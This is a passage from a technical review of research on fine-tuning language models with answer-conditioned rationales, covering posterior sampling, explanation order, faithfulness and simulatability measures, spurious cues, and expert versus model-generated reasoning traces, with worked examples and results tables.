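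They then fine-tuned the base model on its own filled-in reasoning for all 7,473 training questions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 66.1 percent, about the same as with the human solutions, which took it to 64.6. So texts produced with the answer in place can be good training material. The sampling is still only approximate. In one failure the model worked out that 48 pounds of flour would take four 10-pound bags at a total of $40, and ended with the answer it had been given, 50. (The right number of bags is five.)

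### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the writer's distribution can matter. Suppose a model writes only three kinds of text: derivations, confused attempts and justifications. Derivations reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and confused attempts reach it 10 percent of the time. A justification names an answer at once and then argues for it, so on a new question the model has to guess the answer, and it guesses right 30 percent of the time.

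A weak model writes derivations 20 percent of the time, confused attempts 75 percent and justifications 5 percent. Multiplying each share by its success rate and adding the results gives the model's accuracy, 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.27. Dividing each product by 0.27 gives the posterior, which is each kind's share of the model's correct texts. Derivations make up 0.18 / 0.27, or two-thirds, of those texts. If the model learns to write the three kinds in these new proportions, its accuracy rises to 0.64.

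Suppose the training texts come from a writer who knows the answers, and who justifies the answer in 60 percent of the texts and derives it in 40 percent. All of the texts end in the right answer. A model that learns to write in these proportions has an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 on new questions, however good it was before. This doubles the weak model's accuracy. A strong model that already derives 95 percent of the time falls from 0.86 to 0.54.

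| | Derivations | Confused attempts | Justifications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.27 |
| Weak model after posterior samples | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.64 |
| Strong model | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.86 |
| Strong model after posterior samples | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Either model after the informed writer's texts | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.54 |

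Lin and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from posterior samples. Rationales from the posterior have an average success rate of μ + Var/μ, where μ is the model's current accuracy on a question and Var is the variance of the success rate across the rationales it might write. This average is never below μ, and the gain is large when a model usually fails but sometimes writes a much better rationale. For the weak model, the variance is about 0.101, so the formula gives 0.27 + 0.101/0.27, which is again 0.64. A second round of posterior sampling would raise the average to 0.85.

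The strong model's loss doesn't show up in the training objective. For any writer q, the log-probability of the right answer has a lower bound:

log p(a | x) ≥ E_q[log p(a | x, r)] − KL(q(r | x, a) ‖ p(r | x))

E_q is an average over the writer's texts, and KL measures how far the writer's distribution is from the model's. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains that the first term favors rationales that lead to the right answer, and the second limits how much they can differ from what the model would write given only the question. Fine-tuning on the writer's texts raises this bound. When the writer samples from the posterior, the bound starts equal to the true value, so raising it must raise the true value too. For other writers, the bound starts below the true value, so it can rise while the true value falls. For the strong model,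 with the numbers converted back to probabilities, the bound rises from 0.06 to 0.47 while the accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.54.

The example assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the writer's proportions exactly. A model may move only part of the way toward them, and if the strong model moved halfway, its accuracy would be 0.70. The example also keeps the success rates fixed, although good derivations could teach a model new methods and make its own derivations more reliable. A weak model's derivations would probably succeed less often than a strong model's.

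The most important assumption is that naming the answer first makes it less likely to be right. Horvitz and colleagues found evidence for this when they let a model fill in its text in any order. It produced the answer at step 17 on average, instead of step 84, and solved 53.4 percent of 500 GSM8K problems, compared with 79.0 percent when it wrote from left to right. In one case it gave $48 as the price of some glasses within ten steps, then filled in a calculation that added $30 and $18. The correct price was $64. The early answer may not account for the whole difference, since the model also wrote about a third less text when it could choose the order.

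### What the argument predicts

In the example, the informed writer's texts help any model whose accuracy is below 0.54 and harm any model above it. More generally, fine-tuning on a writer's texts should help if the same mix of texts, written without the answer, would succeed more often than the model does now. Weak models may therefore gain from answer-conditioned texts that harm strong ones. The weak model in the example would still have done better if trained on its own correct attempts (0.64 instead of 0.54), so a gain over the starting point doesn't show that providing the answer was the best choice. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that one weaker model improved on answer-conditioned traces but improved more on answer-blind ones.

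That alternative is available only if the model sometimes succeeds. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts, then gave it the answers and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged more than half of the resulting texts coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer. One question asked which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it actually produces. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power and hardly considered geothermal. With the answer, it wrote that water supply varies by season and place while a geothermal plant can run continuously. For questions like these, answer-conditioned texts may be the only correct ones a model can produce, and even imperfect ones could be useful. But GPT-5 assessed only the text, and a coherent text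 may still depend on a choice the model could not have made without the answer.

A related training method gives some indirect evidence about model size. In on-policy self-distillation, the student model writes its own attempt and is trained at each point towards the next-word predictions of a copy of itself that can see a solution. Hossain and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 points for one with 4 billion and 0.14 points for one with 8 billion. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) cites losses of up to 17 percent in models built for long reasoning. These results fit the prediction, but the student here gets corrections to its own text rather than imitating a finished one.

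That difference can change what a student learns. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the student must write a string of binary digits that are all the same. The teacher knows a randomly chosen digit and recommends it at every position, so it always succeeds. A student that can't see the digit learns nothing from this advice on its own random strings, because the advice averages out to half zeros and half ones. If it imitated the teacher's finished strings instead, it could learn to guess the first digit and copy it after that. A model that trains on finished answer-first rationales is in much the same position as the imitating student, except that a wrong first guess on a mathematics problem makes the result wrong.

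The harm should also be greatest where the answer has to be derived. If a model could immediately name the right answer 85 percent of the time, as it might on general knowledge questions, training on the informed writer's texts would leave the strong model unchanged at 0.87. If it could do so only 5 percent of the time, as on a hard competition problem, training on the same texts would lower the strong model from 0.86 to 0.39. Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with harm that was larger on harder mathematics and absent on multiple-choice tests.

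Even perfect posterior samples can slightly strengthen the answer-first habit. In the example, they raise the weak model's share of justifications from 5.0 to 5.6 percent, because a guess is correct more often than this model's average text. A second round lowers the share to 2.6 percent, because by then the model does better than guessing.

Posterior sampling rewards any text that reaches the right answer, and Phan and colleagues saw correct answers reached for wrong reasons. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) states that the posterior is sure to favor another quality, such as brevity or sound logic, only if that quality doesn't tend to go with wrong answers among the texts the model already writes. Faithfulness is harder to fit into this scheme, because neither term of the training objective refers to the process that produced a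 text.

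## Crowd-written explanations: whether the model's answer depends on them

A self-rationalizing model has to write either the answer or the rationale first, and the order limits how the two can be related. As before, x is the question, r the rationale and a the answer. A model that explains first produces its output with probability

p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

and a model that answers first produces it with probability

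p(a | x) p(r | x, a).

In the second case the model answers before it explains, so the answer depends only on the question and not on the explanation that follows. Training on rationales can still change which answers the model gives, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation.

### Which comes first

When Camburu and colleagues introduced e-SNLI in 2018, they compared explaining a label after choosing it with writing the explanation first. Their predict-then-explain network chose a label for a pair of sentences and then wrote an explanation. It labeled about 84 percent of the test pairs correctly, roughly the same as a network trained on labels alone. But when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about 35 percent of its explanations for correctly labeled pairs were right. For the opposite order, they used one network to write an explanation from the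 two sentences and a second to choose a label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 82 percent, while the share of correct explanations rose to about 64 percent.

The second network's label has to depend on the explanation, which is its only input. But e-SNLI explanations nearly always reveal their label, so the first network may have chosen a label and then expressed it in the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) raised this objection to two-stage systems in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* and tested it with the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. One copy was trained to write rationales from the question alone, and another to write an answer followed by a rationale. A separate model then had to pick the correct answer from the rationale and the answer choices, without the question. On the first version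 of CoS-E, it picked correctly from 62.0 percent of the rationales that followed an answer and 53.5 percent of those written without one. Training on the answers apparently helped T5 write rationales that pointed to the right option. On e-SNLI, which has far more training examples for each label, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, repeated the comparison with rationales from a language model. They gave Mistral-7B the questions and correct answers from three multiple-choice tests and asked it why each answer was right. Then they fine-tuned three small student models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, with the rationale before the answer, after it, or left out. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1 percent without rationales, 67.2 percent with the rationale before the answer and 70.9 percent with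 the rationale after it. For all nine combinations of student and test, scores were lowest without rationales and highest with the rationale after the answer.

So a student can become more accurate by training on rationales that it doesn't use when it answers. The comparison between putting the rationale before the answer and putting it after is less clear, because most of Mistral's rationales may begin by stating the answer. The sample rationales in its instructions all begin with "The answer is", a letter and "because", and so does a training example that Wadhwa and colleagues print. A student that learned to write such a rationale before its answer would state the answer within a few words, justify it, and then repeat it as the official label. If most of the rationales began this way, both groups of students were answering first, and we can learn little from the experiment about students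 that reason before they answer.

Two experiments with T5 found no benefit from either order. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used rationales from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that explained its reasoning before giving its own answer. *KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used rationales that people had written for the datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

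| Experiment | Student | Test | No rationale | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | GPT-2 | CommonsenseQA | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | GPT-2 | OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | T5-Base | CommonsenseQA | 58.68 | 51.97 | 55.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | T5-Base | OpenBookQA | 55.85 | 48.90 | 50.25 |
| Chan and colleagues | T5-Base | CommonsenseQA, with ECQA rationales | 62.02 | 54.60 | 56.09 |
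| Chan and colleagues | T5-Base | OpenBookQA | 57.93 | 55.53 | 53.93 |
| Chan and colleagues | T5-Large | OpenBookQA | 65.60 | 61.87 | 61.93 |

The answer-first students did better than the rationale-first students in most rows, but with T5 both did worse than students that never saw a rationale. (Chan and colleagues found one exception on another test, StrategyQA, where T5-Large rose from 57.6 to 63.7 percent with the rationale first.)

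Poor rationales may explain part of Wang and colleagues' result. GPT-NeoX answered only 38.4 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so many of its rationales probably argued for wrong answers. This can't explain Chan and colleagues' result, because the people who wrote those rationales were explaining the correct answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that learning to write rationales may conflict with learning to choose answers, which is plausible because most of the training signal comes from the rationale. But Wadhwa and colleagues' students also had to learn both, and they improved. Those students were a different type of model from T5, were mostly larger, and learned from rationales by a different kind of author, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

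### What a model learns from an explanation it doesn't use

To find out what their student models were learning, Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words within each rationale. When the scrambled text came after the answer, accuracy dropped by at most 3 points, and usually by less than 2. GPT-2 still scored 69.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. When the scrambled text came before the answer, accuracy dropped by 25 to 54 points. Gemma-2B scored 20.5 percent on a test with two options per question, where guessing would give 50 percent, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer.

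They also cut the rationales, which averaged 36 tokens, to the 15 tokens that most affected the label according to a gradient-based measure. Students trained with these tokens after the answer did about as well as those trained with whole rationales, even when the tokens were in random order. Fifteen words chosen by a standard measure of similarity to the answer gave almost no improvement. The benefit apparently came from words that connect the question to its answer, such as "strength" and "throw" for a question about whether a bodybuilder or a nerd can pitch a baseball faster, and didn't require an argument.

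These words can help because training the model to predict them from the question and the answer adjusts the parameters that process the question. There is some evidence of this inside the model. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated the probability GPT-2 gave the right label at each layer, using questions that all versions of the model got right. In 80 percent of these cases, the version trained with rationales after the answer gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The version trained without rationales didn't reach that level until layer 44.

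Chan and colleagues went further and kept the rationale out of the output. A teacher copy of T5 received each question with its human rationale, and a student copy learned to match the teacher's internal states from the question alone. With T5-Base, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 57.9 to 61.5 percent. When they gave each question another question's rationale, the student did much worse. But on ECQA, the method lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 56.1 percent. Chan and colleagues blame the rationales, which they say usually rephrase the question and answer. Raters in Sun and colleagues' study had judged that most ECQA rationales add background knowledge, so either the two groups had different standards or a rationale that informs a person doesn't necessarily help a model.

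All of these students are small and old by current standards. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) found a related effect in 13 newer models without training them. They told each model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. Accuracy was higher than when they asked for the answer alone in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The accuracy of Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 19.8 to 28.7 percent on AMC 8, a mathematics contest for middle-school students, but by only 1.5 points on GSM8K.

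The instruction to justify the answer must have changed how the model computed it, since the justification itself didn't exist yet when the model answered. Sin and colleagues think that a model prepares for later words while it produces the current one, so having to justify an answer affects which answer it chooses. As evidence, they found that asking for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer worked less well. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 35.9 percent with a justification, 34.5 percent with a confidence rating and 32.6 percent with a summary.

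They also fine-tuned ten of the models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. The loss covered only the words of the justification, with the question and answer already given, so the model got no direct training on the answer. The fine-tuned models beat plain direct answering in 82 of 90 comparisons. The instruction alone produced most of the gain, but fine-tuning did better than the instruction in 66 of the 90. Justifications that a model had written itself, with the right answer in view, worked better than those from a stronger model. On GPQA, for example, Mistral Small scored 45.2 percent after training on its own justifications and 36.4 percent after training on the stronger model's.

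Here, answer-conditioned training texts raised accuracy even though the training deliberately taught the model to answer first. The baseline is low, however, because the models in the comparison weren't allowed to reason before answering. Even after fine-tuning, Llama-3.3 solved 36.0 percent of the GSM8K problems, while Horvitz and colleagues' model solved 79.0 percent of a sample of them by working from left to right. Justifying an answer afterwards seems to recover only a little of the accuracy a model loses by not working the problem out first. Sin and colleagues also cite two studies of vision tasks in which fine-tuning models to answer first and then explain gave worse results than training without reasoning.

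### Explanations that come first and go unused

Putting the explanation before the answer makes it possible for the answer to depend on it, but the answer may still not do so. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. For a second set of models, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze had a well-formed log of a search through a different maze.

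On mazes like those in their training data, models trained without traces found a valid path 10.0 percent of the time, models trained on correct traces 79.9 percent, and models trained on swapped traces 83.3 percent. On another type of maze, which resembles a cave with open chambers and loops, models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained on correct ones, at 89.1 against 56.2 percent. Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, although its earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

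The A* algorithm wasn't given the path before it searched, so these traces are answer-blind and the experiment doesn't test rationalization. It does show that text written before the answer can greatly improve accuracy without containing any useful information about the problem. One possible reason is that each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they put meaningless filler tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them, but never as much as with rationales.

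Swapped traces did no harm, whereas scrambled rationales before the answer were very harmful. A swapped trace still has a regular form that a model can learn to write, but the next word of a scrambled sentence is close to unpredictable. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 percent.

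Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path without producing a valid trace. On easy mazes, 93.2 percent of their correct paths came with a valid trace, but on the hardest mazes only 51.8 percent did. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy in the cave-like mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid trace from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

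Wang and colleagues designed PINTO to make the answer depend more on the explanation. GPT-NeoX writes a rationale supporting each answer option, without being told which option is right. A T5 model then reads the question, the options and one rationale at a time, and scores the option that the rationale supports. Because every option has a rationale, having one doesn't indicate that an option is right.

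T5 could still ignore the rationales and rely on patterns in the questions. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues also trained it on damaged rationales, which they had either hidden completely or altered by replacing 30 percent of the tokens with random ones. For these they used a less confident target,

Q′ = (1 − ε) Q + ε U

where Q gives all the probability to the correct option, U spreads it evenly over the options, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. This teaches T5 to be unsure when the rationale is missing or garbled. PINTO reached 61.7 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared with 59.5 percent for the same system without the extra training and 58.7 percent for T5 with no rationales.

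They then tested how much the rationales mattered by giving T5 rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same options. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 points without the extra training. The extra training made the answers more sensitive to the rationales, but the drops were still small. Although the swapped rationales may have contained useful facts about the options, T5 seems to have taken most of what it needed from the question and the options.

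### Testing whether answer and explanation are linked

When a model writes its answer first, the answer can't depend on the written explanation, but both might come from the same internal process. If they didn't, the explanation would have little to do with the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues worried that a large model could learn to choose labels and to imitate human rationales as two separate skills. They devised two tests for this and ran them on T5 models that answered first.

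The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words inside the model. If the same process produces the answer and the rationale, both should break down at about the same level of noise. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". With noise of variance 15, T5 still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At variance 20, it produced neither an option nor an explanation. Across the first version of CoS-E, accuracy and rationale quality both collapsed as the variance rose from 15 to 20.

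The second test checks whether the same input words matter for both the label and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the words with the most influence on the label, hid the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of them, and retrained the model. This worsened the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words with the most influence on the rationale also worsened the labels more than random hiding did. T5 passed both tests on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E.

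A model that fails these tests is unlikely to explain its answers faithfully, but passing them is only weak evidence that it does. Wiegreffe and colleagues present the tests as necessary conditions only. Noise in the question can disturb both the answer and the explanation because both depend on the question, even if neither depends on the other. A model could pass both tests if it chose "have fun" because "fun" is often the right answer, then reread the question and wrote a plausible reason.

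To test whether an answer depends on an explanation, an experimenter has to change the explanation, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives its answer before its explanation, changing the explanation cannot change the answer, however closely the two are associated. Later experiments investigate separately whether an explanation reports the real cause of the answer, by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

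### Measuring what an explanation tells its reader

Researchers also judge explanations by *simulatability*, meaning whether they help someone predict the model's answer. They usually train a second model, the simulator, and measure how much more often it predicts the first model's answer when it is given the explanation as well as the question. But an explanation that begins "The answer is B because" gets a high score however bad the reasons are.

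Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by separating the explanations that give the answer away from those that don't. Let ŷᵢ be the model's answer to question xᵢ and rᵢ its explanation. Write 1[ŷᵢ | z] for a quantity that is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷᵢ from the information z, and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from it alone, so let kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | rᵢ]. For each of the two groups, k = 0 and k = 1, with nₖ explanations in it, the average gain is

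Gₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ_{i: kᵢ = k} (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, rᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ])

and the score is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = (G₀ + G₁) / 2.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the simulator correctly predicts 60 answers from the question alone and all 90 with the explanation. For the other 10, it correctly predicts 5 from the question alone and 4 with the explanation. The unadjusted gain is 94 − 65 = 29 points. G₁ is 30/90, or 33.3 points, and G₀ is −1/10, or −10 points. The adjusted score is their average, 11.7 points. It is lower because the 10 explanations that don't leak count for half of the score, and they made the simulator slightly worse.

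Wang and colleagues used this score to compare their explain-first and answer-first students.

| Test | Accuracy, explain first | Accuracy, answer first | LAS, explain first | LAS, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.97 | 55.77 | 11.30 | 6.86 |
| StrategyQA | 50.20 | 54.61 | 1.29 | −2.68 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.90 | 50.25 | 13.76 | 12.30 |
| QASC | 33.34 | 34.53 | 31.82 | 18.48 |

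On all four tests, the answer-first student was more accurate, but its explanations were less informative about its answers. A developer who chose between these students by accuracy would therefore pick that one despite its explanations. PINTO did better on both measures, with an adjusted score of 24.2 on CommonsenseQA.

The score is a weaker measure than the test of faithfulness Wang and colleagues take it to be, because an explanation can help a reader predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. The score also depends on the simulator, which in their experiments was another small T5 model.

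### Reliance on spurious cues

Training on rationales might also make a model rely less on *spurious cues*, which are features that correlate with a label in a dataset but aren't good reasons for choosing it. Many datasets contain them. In SNLI, for example, hypotheses with the word "nobody" are contradictions unusually often, and hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words are entailed unusually often. A model can score well by learning such patterns, then fail on examples where they don't hold. People rarely cite these patterns in their explanations, so learning to write similar explanations could make the model rely more on what the sentences mean.

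Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this in six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained the models to give the label and then a rationale, using human-written rationales from e-SNLI or ECQA. They compared these models with ones trained on labels alone. One of the tests used "hard" examples, whose cues point to the wrong label.

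The effect of rationales on the hard SNLI examples depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 by 3.6 points, but with 50,000 they lowered it by 1.4. With BART, a language model from Facebook, the smaller of two versions gained 1.4 points with 1,000 examples, then lost 4.5 with 10,000 and 2.8 with 100,000. The larger version gained 2.0 points with 1,000 examples and showed no clear loss with more. The smaller T5 lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points at every training-set size from 2,500 examples up. On CommonsenseQA the effects were mixed and mostly small compared with the uncertainty, perhaps because that dataset has fewer cues. Ross and colleagues found 43 in it and 3,496 in SNLI.

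This pattern may occur because a thousand labels are too few to make the task clear, so the rationales help to specify it. With a hundred thousand labels the task is clear, and learning to write rationales may only interfere with learning the task.

The content of the rationales mattered too. When Ross and colleagues gave each SNLI example an explanation that belonged to another example, the larger BART lost 2.5 points on the hard examples, whereas the right explanations had raised its score by 2.0. This is consistent with Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that word order hardly matters, since a scrambled rationale still contains words relevant to the question, unlike a swapped one. With ECQA, explanations of the correct option raised the larger BART's test accuracy by 2.2 points. The full paragraphs, which also reject the other options, lowered it by 2.3 points, and explanations of the wrong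 options alone lowered it by 4.1. Shortening the longer texts to the same maximum length didn't remove the harm.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They added artificial cues to the training data, so that an irrelevant feature correlated with the label, then tested the models on data without those cues. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to produce explanations as well as answers reduced the resulting loss of accuracy by 15.4 points on e-SNLI and by 1.2 to 9.1 points on three other tasks. Model-generated explanations also worked.

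Two differences between the studies could account for this. GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger than most of Ross and colleagues' models, and both groups found that larger models tended to benefit more. The studies also used different kinds of cues. No sensible explanation would mention an arbitrary feature planted by a researcher, so learning to explain makes the model rely on it less. But a natural cue, such as word overlap, may appear in the explanations. Many e-SNLI explanations for entailment just repeat the hypothesis, so a model that imitates them could come to rely on overlap even more.

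### Rationales as part of the question

Sun and colleagues reported the largest gains, but their models read the rationales instead of writing them. They fine-tuned T5 on CommonsenseQA and added human rationales to the input for some of the training questions. According to their abstract, adding rationales for 5 percent of the training questions raised performance by 47.22 percent with CoS-E rationales and 57.14 percent with ECQA rationales.

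These are relative gains, and they require a human rationale for every test question. The CoS-E figure comes from the 59 test questions whose rationales add knowledge without revealing the answer. On these, accuracy rose from 40.7 to 59.9 percent, or about 11 more correct answers. The baseline model had never seen a rationale in training, and adding CoS-E rationales to its test questions lowered its overall accuracy from 57.0 to 46.1 percent, so part of the gain may come from the model getting used to the new format.

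In this arrangement the model's answer does depend on the rationale, most strongly where the rationale reveals the answer. With the same training, accuracy rose from 46.8 to 89.0 percent on the questions whose rationales gave the answer away and added no knowledge. ECQA's rationales provided an even easier shortcut because they always discuss the correct option first. After training with 5 percent of them, T5 scored 93.9 percent when the test rationales kept that order and 76.7 percent when Sun and colleagues shuffled their sentences.

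Such a model is of little use for new questions, which don't come with a rationale by someone who knows the answer. Without rationales at test time, T5 fell from 57.0 to 53.8 percent after training with 5 percent of the CoS-E rationales, and to 48.2 percent after training with all of them. Sun and colleagues also had a model write the missing rationales. After training with a few of these generated rationales, T5 scored about 44 percent on questions that came with them. The effect was largest for the unshuffled ECQA rationales. After training with all of them, T5 answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly with the human rationale and 31.4 percent without it.

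## Expert-written solutions compared with model-generated reasoning

Crowd workers' explanations are short and mostly concern questions that a model can often answer without intermediate reasoning. Competition mathematics is a harder test, because a model that answers before working through the problem will usually be wrong. Several groups have fine-tuned models on experts' solutions to such problems and on reasoning generated by other models. Training on the experts' solutions usually improves performance less. This may be because the experts already knew the answers when they wrote the solutions, but that is only one possible reason.

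### Four drafts of fifty solutions

Du and colleagues wanted to know how little training would turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, one that tries approaches, checks them and backtracks. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They took 50 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, most at the level of American high-school competitions and olympiads. One is to find all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z².

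They tested each fine-tuned model on 256 problems from 2024 and 2025 competitions, with 64 attempts at each. Their main measure, pass@1, is the average share of attempts that succeed. Another, maj@64, is the share of problems where the most common of the 64 answers is right. They counted a fine-tuned model as reasoning only if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model without long reasoning, whose pass@1 was 11.7 percent. Fine-tuning on just 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same company, brought pass@1 to 17.1 percent.

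The human solutions came from volunteers, now students, professors and engineers, who had all competed in mathematics. They documented their thinking in great detail in the first draft, under instructions not to imitate the style of reasoning models. The second draft divided each solution into labeled phases, such as restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, meeting an obstacle and trying something else. The third added a passage near the start that works through special cases, a teaching technique Du and colleagues call "going back to the first grade". The fourth presented the steps in the order someone might discover them.

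| Training texts | Number | Average tokens | pass@1 (%) | maj@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first draft | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51 | 15.23 |
| Human, second draft | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04 | 13.28 |
| Human, third draft | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88 | 10.94 |
| Human, fourth draft | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47 | 13.28 |
| Fourth draft, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82 | 17.97 |
| Fourth draft, edited by a model that saw examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03 | 15.62 |
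| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26 | 14.84 |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| No fine-tuning, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.38 | 13.28 |

None of the revisions improved on the first draft. But the human texts may have taught the student little without damaging it, since the student scored about the same when it had 20 traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

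Length can't explain the gap between the human texts and the QwQ traces. When Du and colleagues selected shorter QwQ traces, averaging 2,421 tokens, pass@1 was still 19.7 percent. The training settings might explain some of the gap. Du and colleagues chose them by trying several on the QwQ traces, then used them for every dataset. With a learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) ten times higher, the same QwQ traces gave only 6.5 percent, and with one ten times lower, 8.5 percent. The human texts might also have done better with settings chosen for them.

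### Was it the order of writing?

Du and colleagues' diagnosis was that people write up a solution after solving the problem and put conclusions before the supporting steps. This is close to the worry about answer-conditioned texts, and some of the group's other results are relevant to that worry.

The fourth draft scored only 0.6 points higher than the third and stayed below the first, which suggests that the order of presentation wasn't the main problem. This is weak evidence, however, because the volunteers already knew the solutions. They were reconstructing a plausible order of discovery and couldn't restore false starts they had forgotten.

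The solutions from the non-reasoning model are a better test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the student trained to follow instructions, attempted each problem 1,024 times from the question alone. Du and colleagues prompted it to think aloud, doubt itself and leave its mistakes in, then kept the correct solutions of at least 1,000 tokens. There were 50 times as many of these as human solutions, but the student trained on them reached only 12.3 percent. When 20 QwQ traces were added to the prompt as examples, the student trained on the resulting solutions reached 11.5 percent. So a text can fail to teach reasoning even if its author didn't know the answer.

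Adding signs of search afterwards didn't help either. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct add self-questioning to its own solutions, or insert three to six mistakes from a failed attempt and then correct them. Student models trained on the edited texts scored between 11.1 and 12.4 percent. Deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces lowered pass@1 only from 19.3 to 18.7 percent. Training on traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer worked as well as training on correct ones, with a score of 21.2 percent.

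Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the QwQ traces matters more than their wording or correctness. Knowing the answer could still play a role, since an author who knows it has little reason to search. But QwQ never wrote its traces knowing the answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have lost their value if it had. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, question an assumption behind the diagnosis. They argue that a trace may look like human scratch work without serving the same purpose for the model, so it may not show how the model found its answer.

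The intended reader also affects how experts write. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, distinguish two kinds of gap in training texts. A *didactic shortcut* is a step that an expert omits because a human reader can supply it, as in "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A *rationalization shortcut* is a step that a model justifies badly or not at all because it has been given the result it has to reach. Mendes and colleagues attribute the weakness of expert solutions to didactic shortcuts and the lack of any backtracking. Didactic shortcuts are a separate problem from rationalization, because an expert who knows the answer could still write out every step.

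### Model attempts that reach the wrong answer

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared the human solutions in MATH and GSM8K with attempts by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model. For each problem, they sampled 64 attempts and picked one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, where both existed. They fine-tuned smaller models on each set. The table gives the highest percent accuracy each smaller model reached during training. The last column gives the better of the model's scores with no examples and with four examples in the prompt.

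| Student | Test | Human solutions | Model attempts, wrong answer | Model attempts, right answer | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 19 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 56 | 53 | 52 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 | 25 |
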